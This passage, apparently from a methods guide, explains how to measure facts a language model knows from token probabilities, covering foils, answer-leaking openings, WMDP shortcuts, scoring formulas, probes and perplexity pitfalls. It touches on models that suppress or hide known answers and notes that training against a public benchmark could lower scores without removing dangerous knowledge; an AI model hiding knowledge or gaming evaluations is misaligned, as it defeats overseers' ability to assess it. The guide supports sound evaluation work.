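A foil must also make the sentence false. "The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 began after the death of Zhou Enlai" is literally true, because Zhou died in 1976. Few people would write that sentence, but rewording the prompt as "The death that set off the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 was that of" avoids the problem. Zhou is then a hard test, because mourning for him led to an earlier protest in the same square. A model that only associates the square with a dead politician could easily give his name a higher probability than Hu's. Zhou is also much more famous than Hu, so if Hu's name still scores higher, its general frequency can't be the reason. Ye Jianying is less well known, so using him as the foil is a weaker check against the effect of name frequency.

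Foils should have as many tokens as the target, since names with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities. Names that look equally long can split into different numbers of tokens, so the tester has to count the tokens with the model's own tokenizer. If no foil matches the target, the tester has to correct the score for length.

### Openings that give the answer away

The opening of a test sentence can supply the answer to a model that never learned it. To check for this, a tester hides the informative part of the opening and scores the answer again. If the sentence tests whether a model knows that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn, the tester replaces "Scotland" with "this country" and measures the probability of "unicorn" again. If the probability stays high, it wasn't coming from anything the model had learned about Scotland.

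| Opening | "unicorn", country named | "unicorn", country hidden | "eagle", country hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national animal of Scotland is the | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The national animal of Scotland, a horse with a single horn, is the | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |
| Scotland's coat of arms has a unicorn. The national animal of Scotland is the | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| The national animal of Scotland is a | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

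With the first opening, the probability of "unicorn" falls sharply when the country is hidden, as it should. The second opening describes the animal and the third names it, so the probability stays high. With the fourth, the probability of "unicorn" changes exactly as it does with the first, and the leak shows only in the foil's probability. "A eagle" is ungrammatical, so the article makes "unicorn" 100 times as probable as "eagle" even when the country is hidden. The tester should therefore also score the foils with the informative part hidden.

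Cao and colleagues used this check on BERT-large by blanking out the subject, so that a sentence about one person's birthplace became "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations they tested, the predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6, so the predictions depended largely on the wording. They also built a new set of facts in which no answer was much more common than another. The five most common answers to each type of question covered about 8% of these facts, but the model's five most common predictions made up 52% of all its predictions, and its accuracy was 16.5%. Today's models are far stronger than BERT, so their predictions may depend less on the wording, but the check takes only one more pass per sentence.

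An opening can reveal the answer without containing it, as "horse with a single horn" does. When Cao and colleagues put a retrieved paragraph before each sentence, accuracy rose from 35% to 64% where the paragraph contained the answer and fell slightly where it didn't. When they blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in a paragraph, overall accuracy was still 35.7%, compared with 30.4% without a paragraph. Most of that gain came from paragraphs where the model could work out the missing word from the rest.

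The subject's name can also leak the answer. In *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The first answer is therefore weak evidence that the model knew anything about Marais. Poerner and colleagues removed every LAMA item where the answer was part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all items and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and dropped the item if the answer was among its top three guesses. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. By this standard, Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace is a poor test item, because the name suggests Korea. Replacing the name with an invented one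 of the same origin would reveal this leak, but hiding the whole name wouldn't, because that also removes the clue.

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) found that unrelated information in the prompt steered the output of 13 leading models. The opening of a test sentence should therefore include only the details needed to test the fact.

### Paraphrases and controls

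A model may do well or badly on a single wording for reasons unrelated to whether it knows the fact. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) notes that in biomedical tests, most predictions closely follow the template. Testing several paraphrases shows whether a result holds when the wording changes.

Testers should choose paraphrases for their meaning before they run the model, and report all of them, including those that score badly. Cao and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the best-scoring wording doesn't necessarily bring out the most knowledge. For the place where someone worked, the sentence "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y", which states a different fact, scored 40%. The second wording did better because the cities it led the model to predict happened to match the common answers in the test.

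Control sentences show whether the test works on this model. If a censored model gives low probability to both Hu Yaobang and Hirohito, the prompt format may be at fault, or the model may be weak in general. If only Hu Yaobang gets low probability, the model either lacks that fact or suppresses it. The controls have to be about as hard as the tested fact. Fame is only a rough guide to difficulty, so it is better to choose controls whose targets get about the same probability as the tested target in a comparable uncensored model. Hirohito may be too easy, so a tester could add a harder control, such as "The reign of China's Yongzheng Emperor began after the death of the", with the target "Kangxi Emperor".

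Controls for dangerous knowledge usually come from ordinary science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, but left out virology because it overlapped with the knowledge being tested. Controls that are too close to the tested topic can be misleading. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), using unlearning to remove hazardous biology from a model also sharply lowered its score on introductory virology. A low score on such a control would make the test look faulty, when in fact the training had affected the control topic too.

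### WMDP and its shortcuts

WMDP is a multiple-choice set often used to test knowledge of dangerous subjects. In the refusal study, Llama almost never refused its questions when told to answer with a letter. Li and colleagues describe a version with 4,157 questions, somewhat larger than the one in that study. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

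The questions deliberately avoid the most dangerous information. They cover earlier steps towards it (precursors), closely related topics (neighbours), and single parts of something that is dangerous only when complete (components). Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The argument from low scores is weaker because they took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, a method that badly underestimated Gemma-7b on MMLU.

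The problem with high scores is that many of the questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their own 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered text, scored only 52.8%. The correct answer is often the longest because question writers tend to qualify it carefully and put less care into the wrong ones. When O'Brien and colleagues later had a language model write new questions, they told it to keep the answers similar in length and to avoid making the correct one the longest.

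The computer security questions have similar flaws. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after trying to reverse unlearning. The correct answer was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where the attempt raised accuracy, and in one of the other seven. The sample is too small to conclude much from, but some of the questions are plainly badly worded. One asks what the "max_len" setting does in a software-testing program, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. The setting's name gives away the answer, just as "Fiat Multipla" gives away "Fiat".

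### The robust and cloze subsets

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller sets from the 1,273 biology questions, each designed to deal with a different problem.

To build the robust subset, O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the four answers without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the questions, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868. If the models' correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so they were probably responding to the same cues.

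Some of those cues may have been legitimate. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is about recycling and pick the only recyclable item, which takes knowledge. Dropping every question that models can answer from the options alone removes questions answered in either way, so part of the fall in scores on the robust subset may come from losing questions that tested knowledge fairly.

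The filter also kept questions that one or two of the three models had guessed correctly. The published percentages imply that these models would still get between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 right without seeing the questions. That is close to chance, but the filter guarantees a low figure for the models used to build it. A different model might find cues that these three missed.

The cloze subset removes the options from the prompt. The model receives the question followed by one candidate answer, in four separate runs, and the answer with the highest log-probability, corrected for length, counts as the model's choice. This is forced scoring, with the wrong options as foils. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option or those asking which of several options is the most serious. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify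 these questions and removed the 197 it marked from the full set, leaving 1,076. The cloze subset can therefore still contain questions that the robust subset excludes. The model never sees the answers together, so it can't spot the odd one out. But the answers are often whole clauses full of stock phrases, so the scores don't isolate the words that carry the fact.

O'Brien and colleagues give these scores for other developers' models:

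| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 dropped as guessable | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |

Llama's score falls by 26 points from the full set to the cloze subset. Guessing doesn't explain all of this drop, because the cloze format also stops the model from recognising a correct answer by comparing it with the others, and penalises a model that would have expressed the right idea in different words. The two sets also contain different questions, so the gap between their scores can't isolate the effect of the format.

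### Why testers use proxies

A test sentence contains its own answer. This is harmless when the answer is the date of a protest, but a collection of test sentences about weapons would be a list of correct statements with the important words marked. Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question they considered sensitive, and removed flagged questions immediately. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. Developers and governments test more sensitive knowledge, but they keep the questions private, so outsiders can't check how well they were written. Restricting access also keeps the questions out of the training data of later models, which could otherwise memorize the answers and make the test a poor measure of what they know.

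A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the knowledge it stands for. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, but it covers only two models and one unlearning method. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they may share the cues that make the public ones easy to guess. That would make the two scores more similar regardless of what the models knew.

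The proxy can overestimate or underestimate a model's dangerous knowledge. Some of the biology questions cover material an unskilled person could find through routine online searches, so a model may know all of it without knowing anything rarer and more dangerous. A developer who trains against a public benchmark could also lower the model's score without removing the dangerous knowledge.

A further drawback of a proxy is that a refusing model will often answer questions that are mild enough to publish. Llama seldom refused WMDP questions, even in open-ended form. Accurate results on those questions therefore don't show that reading probabilities would work on the information a model is trained hardest to withhold.

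## Turning probabilities into a score

Forced scoring gives the tester a log-probability for each token of the target and of each foil. The tester must combine these into a score, and two reasonable formulas can give opposite results for the same model and fact. An answer's length, its wording and the fame of any name in it all affect its probability, whether or not the model knows the fact, and formulas differ in which of these effects they correct for.

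### Total and length-normalised probability

The simplest score is P(t | c), the probability of the target *t* after the opening *c*. It is the product of the target's token probabilities. This score works well when the target and the foils have the same number of tokens, but otherwise it favours the shorter answer.

Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens in the target. This amounts to averaging the log-probabilities:

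P_norm(t | c) = P(t | c)^(1/n)

The 0.71 for Virginia Woolf's name was a score of this kind. Normalisation can favour long names too much, because their later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose a three-token name has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a one-token name has a probability of 0.3. The long name has an overall probability of 0.081, so it ranks below the short one. After normalisation it scores 0.43 and ranks above the short one, although the model is three times as likely to start with the short name.

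Per-token scores also depend on the tokenizer. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models can give every string the same total probability but different per-token scores, because their tokenizers split the strings differently. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters or bytes avoids this. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, notes that the two kinds of normalisation differ little when answers are long or similar in length. The choice can matter for names, because they are short and vary in length.

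### Competing wordings and the neutral opening

A model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the right option, so "puddle" can rank higher. GPT-3 also ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

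Competing wordings can't change the winner if the probability on all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, a condition given in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). For example, if the target has 0.5, the best foil 0.2 and the other foils 0.1 together, 0.2 remains for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of the best foil, that foil would reach only 0.4. In ordinary prose, where a sentence can continue in many ways, the probability outside the list is usually too large to meet this condition.

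A tester can also list the acceptable wordings of an answer and add up their probabilities. This suits names with a few known variants, as long as the tester counts nothing twice. For example, "United States" is the beginning of "United States of America", so its probability already includes that of the longer name unless the tester also includes a token that ends the answer.

Holtzman and colleagues' own solution compares the probability of the answer after the real opening with its probability after a neutral opening *c₀*, which indicates the kind of answer but leaves out the question:

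R(t) = ln P(t | c) − ln P(t | c₀)

For "The bar closed because", their neutral opening was just "because". Using no opening at all worked badly, since the models gave erratic probabilities to isolated phrases. The name for this score is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, and it measures how much the opening raises the probability of the answer. Here is how it might work for the Tiananmen sentence, with invented probabilities and "The protests began after the death of" as the neutral opening:

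| Name | Full opening | Neutral opening | Ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Yaobang | 0.15 | 0.001 | 150 | 5.0 |
| Zhou Enlai | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.3 |

Zhou has the higher total probability, but his name is likely in any sentence about a death and protests. Mentioning Tiananmen Square and 1989 raises Hu's probability far more than Zhou's. The same subtraction lowers the score of openings that give the answer away. In the example about Scotland's national animal, naming the country raised the probability of "unicorn" from 0.01 to 0.40, so R is 3.7. When the opening also described a horse with a single horn, naming the country raised the probability only from 0.96 to 0.97, so R is about 0.01.

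Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3, both now long out of date. Depending on the size of the model, the neutral-opening score was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. It also lost badly on some, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 show:

| Test | Total probability | Length-normalised | Neutral opening |
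|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange even without the context, and many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases. Subtracting the answer's general probability removes both clues. That may be useful to a tester, because a model's preference for a stock phrase is weak evidence that it knows the particular fact.

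Holtzman and colleagues reversed some of the sentences to show that competing wordings caused the low scores. After "The bar closed because", the endings "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20. When the time came first and they scored the words about the bar closing, both versions got about −12. A tester could likewise score "the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989" after "The death of Hu Yaobang set off" and after the same words with Zhou's name. The scored text is then identical, so its length and wording can't favour either side. But the reversed sentence tests recall in the opposite direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that models often fail to answer a question that reverses the order in which the source text mentioned two things, even when they can recognise the answer in a list.

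Neutral openings may not work well on newer models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring partly trained models. PMI separated models from chance more clearly than the competing score in 66% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% for three models with 7 to 9 billion. Three is a small sample of larger models, and a score that tracks training well isn't necessarily the best measure of a single fact.

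### Comparing the target with the foils

The tester can calculate any of these scores for the foils as well, and then report whether the target comes first, what share of the foils it beats, or how far ahead of the best foil it is. Another option is the target's share of the total:

share(t) = P(t | c) / [P(t | c) + P(f₁ | c) + … + P(fₖ | c)]

where *f₁* to *fₖ* are the foils. Comparison cancels whatever affects all the candidates equally. If a model in chat format puts 0.9 on beginning a refusal and divides the rest among the names in the usual proportions, every name becomes ten times less probable, but their ranking and their shares stay the same. Comparison doesn't cancel differences in length or fame, so it complements the other corrections rather than replacing them.

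Recording only whether the target came first discards a lot of information. Qian and colleagues point out that a model's probability for the right answer can rise steadily during training without improving its accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable. They also show that two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in question format, normalisation, final measure and how they combined results.

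### Asking the model to judge an answer

Instead of reading the probability of the answer itself, a tester can show the model a question with a proposed answer and read the probability that it judges the answer correct. Anthropic introduced this score as P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one common version, the prompt offers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the score is

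P(True) = P("A") / [P("A") + P("B")]

Since the scored token is the same for every answer, length and competing wordings no longer affect the score directly. The drawback is that the tester is again asking the model a question, which it may refuse to answer. The score would not reveal a refusal, because the formula ignores every token except the two letters, so the tester also needs to check the letters' combined probability, as in a multiple-choice test.

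The judgement may also lean heavily towards one reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model replied "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions. The probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a larger difference than a randomly chosen invalid one, known as the AUC, was 0.887, where 0.5 is chance.

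Using letters as answers carries a further risk. When Villuri and colleagues used "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, a 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in almost every pair. A tester using P(True) should try the words "yes" and "no" as well as letters, and swap the letters to see whether the result holds.

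### *Inside-Out*: knowledge as a share of pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set several of these scores against an internal probe. To do so, they needed a definition of knowledge that works with any score. They take all the correct wordings of an answer and all the plausible wrong answers, and form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge, K, according to a given score is

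K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. Being able to rank answers may or may not count as "knowledge", but the definition has a practical advantage over marking one reply because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to write.

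Gekhman and colleagues tested the assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are specific and hard to guess. For each question, they collected one reply made by picking the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 more drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The reference answer was missing from these replies for 64% of the questions, so they added it manually. They tested only one phrasing of each question to save computing time.

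Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels themselves, and the model's estimated accuracy was above 99%. Counting only exact matches with the reference answer would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

They then ranked the answers by total probability, by length-normalised probability, by P(True) and by the output of a probe. The probe was a linear classifier, which multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct.

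### The Volvo B58 example

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The candidates include two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. Gemma gave them these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Total probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
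|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

"Volvo" has a higher total probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", so it ranks higher in three pairs. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest total probability, below even the other answers that round to zero, so it ranks higher in none. K is therefore 3/8.

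Length normalisation makes the result worse. The published figures are consistent with two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", so the score for "Volvo" rises to about 0.110 (the square root of 0.012) and the score for "BMW Group" to about 0.114 (the cube root of roughly 0.0015). The wrong answer now scores higher than "Volvo", which beats only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis".

With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". It ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and a tie counts as a miss. "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so P(True) gets five of the eight pairs right. The probe gets all eight right because it scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although the gap between "Volvo" (0.080) and "BMW Group" (0.065) is small.

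The foils matter as much as the score here. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly. Gekhman and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the model's own replies, which included the difficult "BMW". A tester can do the same when a model answers freely, but when a model refuses, the tester has to get foils from somewhere else, such as a comparable model that doesn't refuse.

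### How the probe compared with the other scores

The probe gave the highest average K for every combination of model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best of the other scores was 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is 40%. P(True) was the best of the three output-based scores every time, and it did particularly well in Llama, which explains that model's small gap. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference between the probe and the best output-based score "hidden knowledge".

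For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled replies were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2% if the correct answer's total probability must also be below 0.01. Total probability can rarely detect such cases, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples must have a very low probability and so scores below wrong answers that the model writes often. Total probability is therefore a very demanding test when the foils come from the model's own replies.

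The practical gain was modest until the researchers supplied the correct answer. The most likely reply was right for 21.2% of the questions. Choosing among the sampled replies by total probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing by the probe raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%. Forced scoring has the same advantage because the tester supplies the target, and the model only has to assign it a relatively high probability.

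Models may be able to output some of these answers after all. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) let models write out their reasoning before answering simple factual questions. On one test, this nearly doubled the share of questions that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, got right at least once in many attempts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt may be enough to bring out knowledge that seems to exist only inside a model.

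The 40% figure also depends on which output-based scores the probe had to beat. The paper defines knowledge as hidden only if the probe does better than every possible score based on token probabilities, but the study tried only three. None of them used a neutral opening, which might have helped with a rare wording such as "Volvo Buses".

### Whether a probe reads knowledge or adds it

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task from those examples instead of revealing what the model already represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) demonstrates the problem by giving words arbitrary labels that a probe can only memorise. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also predicted the arbitrary labels with 71.2% accuracy.

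Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe because it has little capacity for working out answers, and they trained it on 2,000 questions that did not overlap with the test. For marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, because learning one spouse would reveal the other. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.

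They also trained the probe on wrong answers that the model had generated itself. If they had used invented ones to which the model assigned low probability, the probe might have learned to recognise probable answers instead of true ones. They trained only on questions where the model's most likely reply was correct, and paired that reply with a wrong answer to the same question. If the correct examples had come from questions the model could answer correctly and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned only to tell easy questions from hard ones.

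These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe learned the tested facts from its training data. But it could still have learned general patterns in the answers, such as a preference for full company names, which would favour "Volvo Buses" without any knowledge of buses. Training a second classifier on the text of the answers alone would test for this. Villuri and colleagues tried something similar on conclusions that models had written, and found that ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. But their models often failed by writing fragments, which is less of a problem with short names.

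The strongest evidence that a probe can read stored knowledge is that its score falls when the knowledge is removed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a model's internal activations to measure which of several answers the model recognised as correct. The recognition score stayed high when the model hid an answer it knew. After unlearning removed the answer, the score fell to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. It would not have fallen if the method itself had supplied the answers.

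How much a probe adds to the output is less certain, and newer results mostly suggest a smaller gap than *Inside-Out* found. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks. Its internal measure beat the probabilities of written-out answers in 34 of 36 comparisons, but did worse than the best method based on answer letters in all 36. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, a probe improved on the YES–NO difference by 0.076 AUC in the smallest model and by 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports gains of 0.002 to 0.06 from adding internal activations to information from the output, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points.

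*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models trained on internal activations (probes) often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, including for language models with 70 billion parameters. But written answers are a weaker baseline than token probabilities. And even if a probe does much better than the probability of a written-out name, a better output-based score might have found the same information.

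### Choosing a score

The safest rule is to choose the score on the control sentences and then apply it unchanged to the tested facts. A tester who tries several scores on the tested facts and reports the best one will sometimes find knowledge by luck. The likely candidates depend on the test:

- If the target and foils have the same number of tokens and are about equally common, compare their total log-probabilities.
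- If they differ in length or fame, subtract each one's log-probability after a neutral opening.
- If the answer has several accepted wordings, add up their probabilities before comparing.
- If the comparison is between models with different tokenizers, use total log-probabilities or divide by characters, not by tokens.
- If the model will judge a proposed answer without refusing, add P(True) as a second measure.

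None of these scores has a cut-off that shows what a model knows for every model and every fact. In the Volvo example, a cut-off of 0.5 on total probability accepts only "BMW", which is wrong. The same cut-off accepts both correct answers and two wrong ones when applied to P(True), and rejects all six answers when applied to the probe, even though the probe ranked them perfectly. Competing wordings and fame shift each probability by a different amount, so no single cut-off can allow for them.

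A cut-off that works in one test can also fail when the wording changes. Villuri and colleagues varied the instructions, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. Accuracy depended mostly on how far the YES–NO differences as a whole had shifted away from zero, while their ranking changed much less. For the model that always replied "YES", moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The same cut-off gave 77% to 83% accuracy with wordings that produced a similar shift, but only 63% to 75% with wordings that produced a different one. A tester therefore has to set the cut-off separately for each model and prompt format, using facts the model is known to have or lack.

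## How the score misleads and how to notice

A model may give the target a high probability without having learned the fact, because the words are common or suit the style of the sentence. It may also have learned the fact but give the target a low probability, because training has shifted the probability to another wording or because the model needs several steps to reach the answer. Some of these errors occur because the opening gives away the answer or because other wordings compete with the target. A tester can usually detect the others by changing one part of the sentence and scoring it again.

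### Common words and related words

Many studies report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The name "Virginia Woolf" has a length-normalised probability of 0.71, so its perplexity is about 1.4. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.1 per token.

A false sentence made of familiar names and phrases can have very low perplexity. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, an English base model from 2019, gave "Napoleon Bonaparte was the first person to send an email" a perplexity of 7.9, compared with an average of 10.2 for 30 sentences about real historical events. Napoleon's name is common, and "was the first person to" is a stock phrase. To separate these effects from knowledge, a tester can hide the subject, as in the Scotland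 example, and score "send an email" again after "He was the first person to".

Words can also score well because they belong to the same topic as the rest of the sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with one sentence describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The models were usually right when the possible sentence was also a typical one, but less often if the impossible word was related to the topic. In the hardest comparison, where the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible word wasn't, no model did better than chance. For example, models tended to prefer "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" to the same sentence ending in "explorer". Smaller models often did better than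 larger ones.

Michaelov and colleagues tested common sense rather than specific facts, but names can be related to a topic in the same way. A tester can check for this by including a clearly wrong answer that is closely tied to the topic. For example, Deng Xiaoping was China's paramount leader during the 1989 protests and lived until 1997. His name is at least as strongly linked to Tiananmen Square as Hu Yaobang's, but it is the wrong completion for "began after the death of". If the model gives Hu's name a higher probability than other politicians' names but a lower one than Deng's, it may have learned only which names appear near "Tiananmen".

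### Toxic compounds and predictable notation

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (2025) measured the perplexity of twelve open-weight models on 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic chemical structures, sorted by an international standard for hazard labels. Every model had lower perplexity on the toxic structures, which looks like evidence of dangerous knowledge. The paper treats this as a bias in the models' core knowledge that could make them better at tasks involving hazardous materials, and adds that it may stem from patterns in the training data.

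One such pattern is familiarity. Regulators, manufacturers and safety officers write a lot about hazardous chemicals, while few people write about most of the harmless compounds in a large database. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested language models on converting a chemical's name or notation into another form. The models got 90.9% right for chemicals from a guidebook for emergency crews, and 77.7% right for 100 chemicals from PubChem, a public database. The paper describes the guidebook chemicals as more common.

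A model probably knows more about a compound it has read more about, so the finding has some value even if familiarity explains it. But toxicity would then not be the cause, and the models should show the same advantage on well-known harmless compounds such as sucrose. Pairing each toxic compound with a non-toxic one that appears about as often in web text would test this.

The notation may also be easier to predict for some compounds than for others. In InChI, a standard way of writing structures as text, ethanol is "InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3". Standard entries all begin with the same nine characters, and the last part, which places the hydrogen atoms, follows largely from the earlier parts. In SMILES, a shorter notation, large molecules often contain patterns that become easier to predict as they repeat. If the toxic compounds in the study had longer strings or more repetition,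 their average perplexity could be lower even if the models had learned nothing more about them. A tester can match the two groups for length and chemical elements, or measure the perplexity of the same strings with a small model trained only on the notation. If the toxic compounds also have lower perplexity under the small model, the notation explains at least part of the difference.

A model may also predict a structure correctly without knowing what the substance is or does. In Surana and colleagues' tests, six models averaged 91.7% when translating between structured forms such as SMILES and InChI, but 60.5% when the task involved common names or the code numbers used in transport. Phi-4 scored highest of the six on structured forms (97.2%) and lowest on recommending what to do in an emergency (25.2%). The prompts may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of translation, because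 only the structured tasks included a worked example and an instruction to reason in steps.

A better test of whether a model knows a chemical structure gives the compound's name in the opening and uses a wrong structure of the same form as the foil. After "The SMILES notation for ethanol is", the target is "CCO" and the foil can be "COC", which describes dimethyl ether. The two strings contain the same letters, so neither length nor chemical elements can favour the target.

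### Real and invented events in classical Chinese

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on classical Chinese. They then measured its perplexity on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 half-invented ones, in which a real event gains a fictional detail. In one half-invented event, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination in 1057, as he really did, and also presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the half-invented ones.

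If perplexity measured how much of a sentence is true, the half-invented events would fall between the other two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that a real person's name leads the model to expect something that person did, which makes a false ending especially improbable. That would be knowledge of a kind, since the model would have learned which people go with which events. But the groups contain different people, dates and endings, so differences in wording could produce the same order. The values for individual sentences show how much the wording matters:

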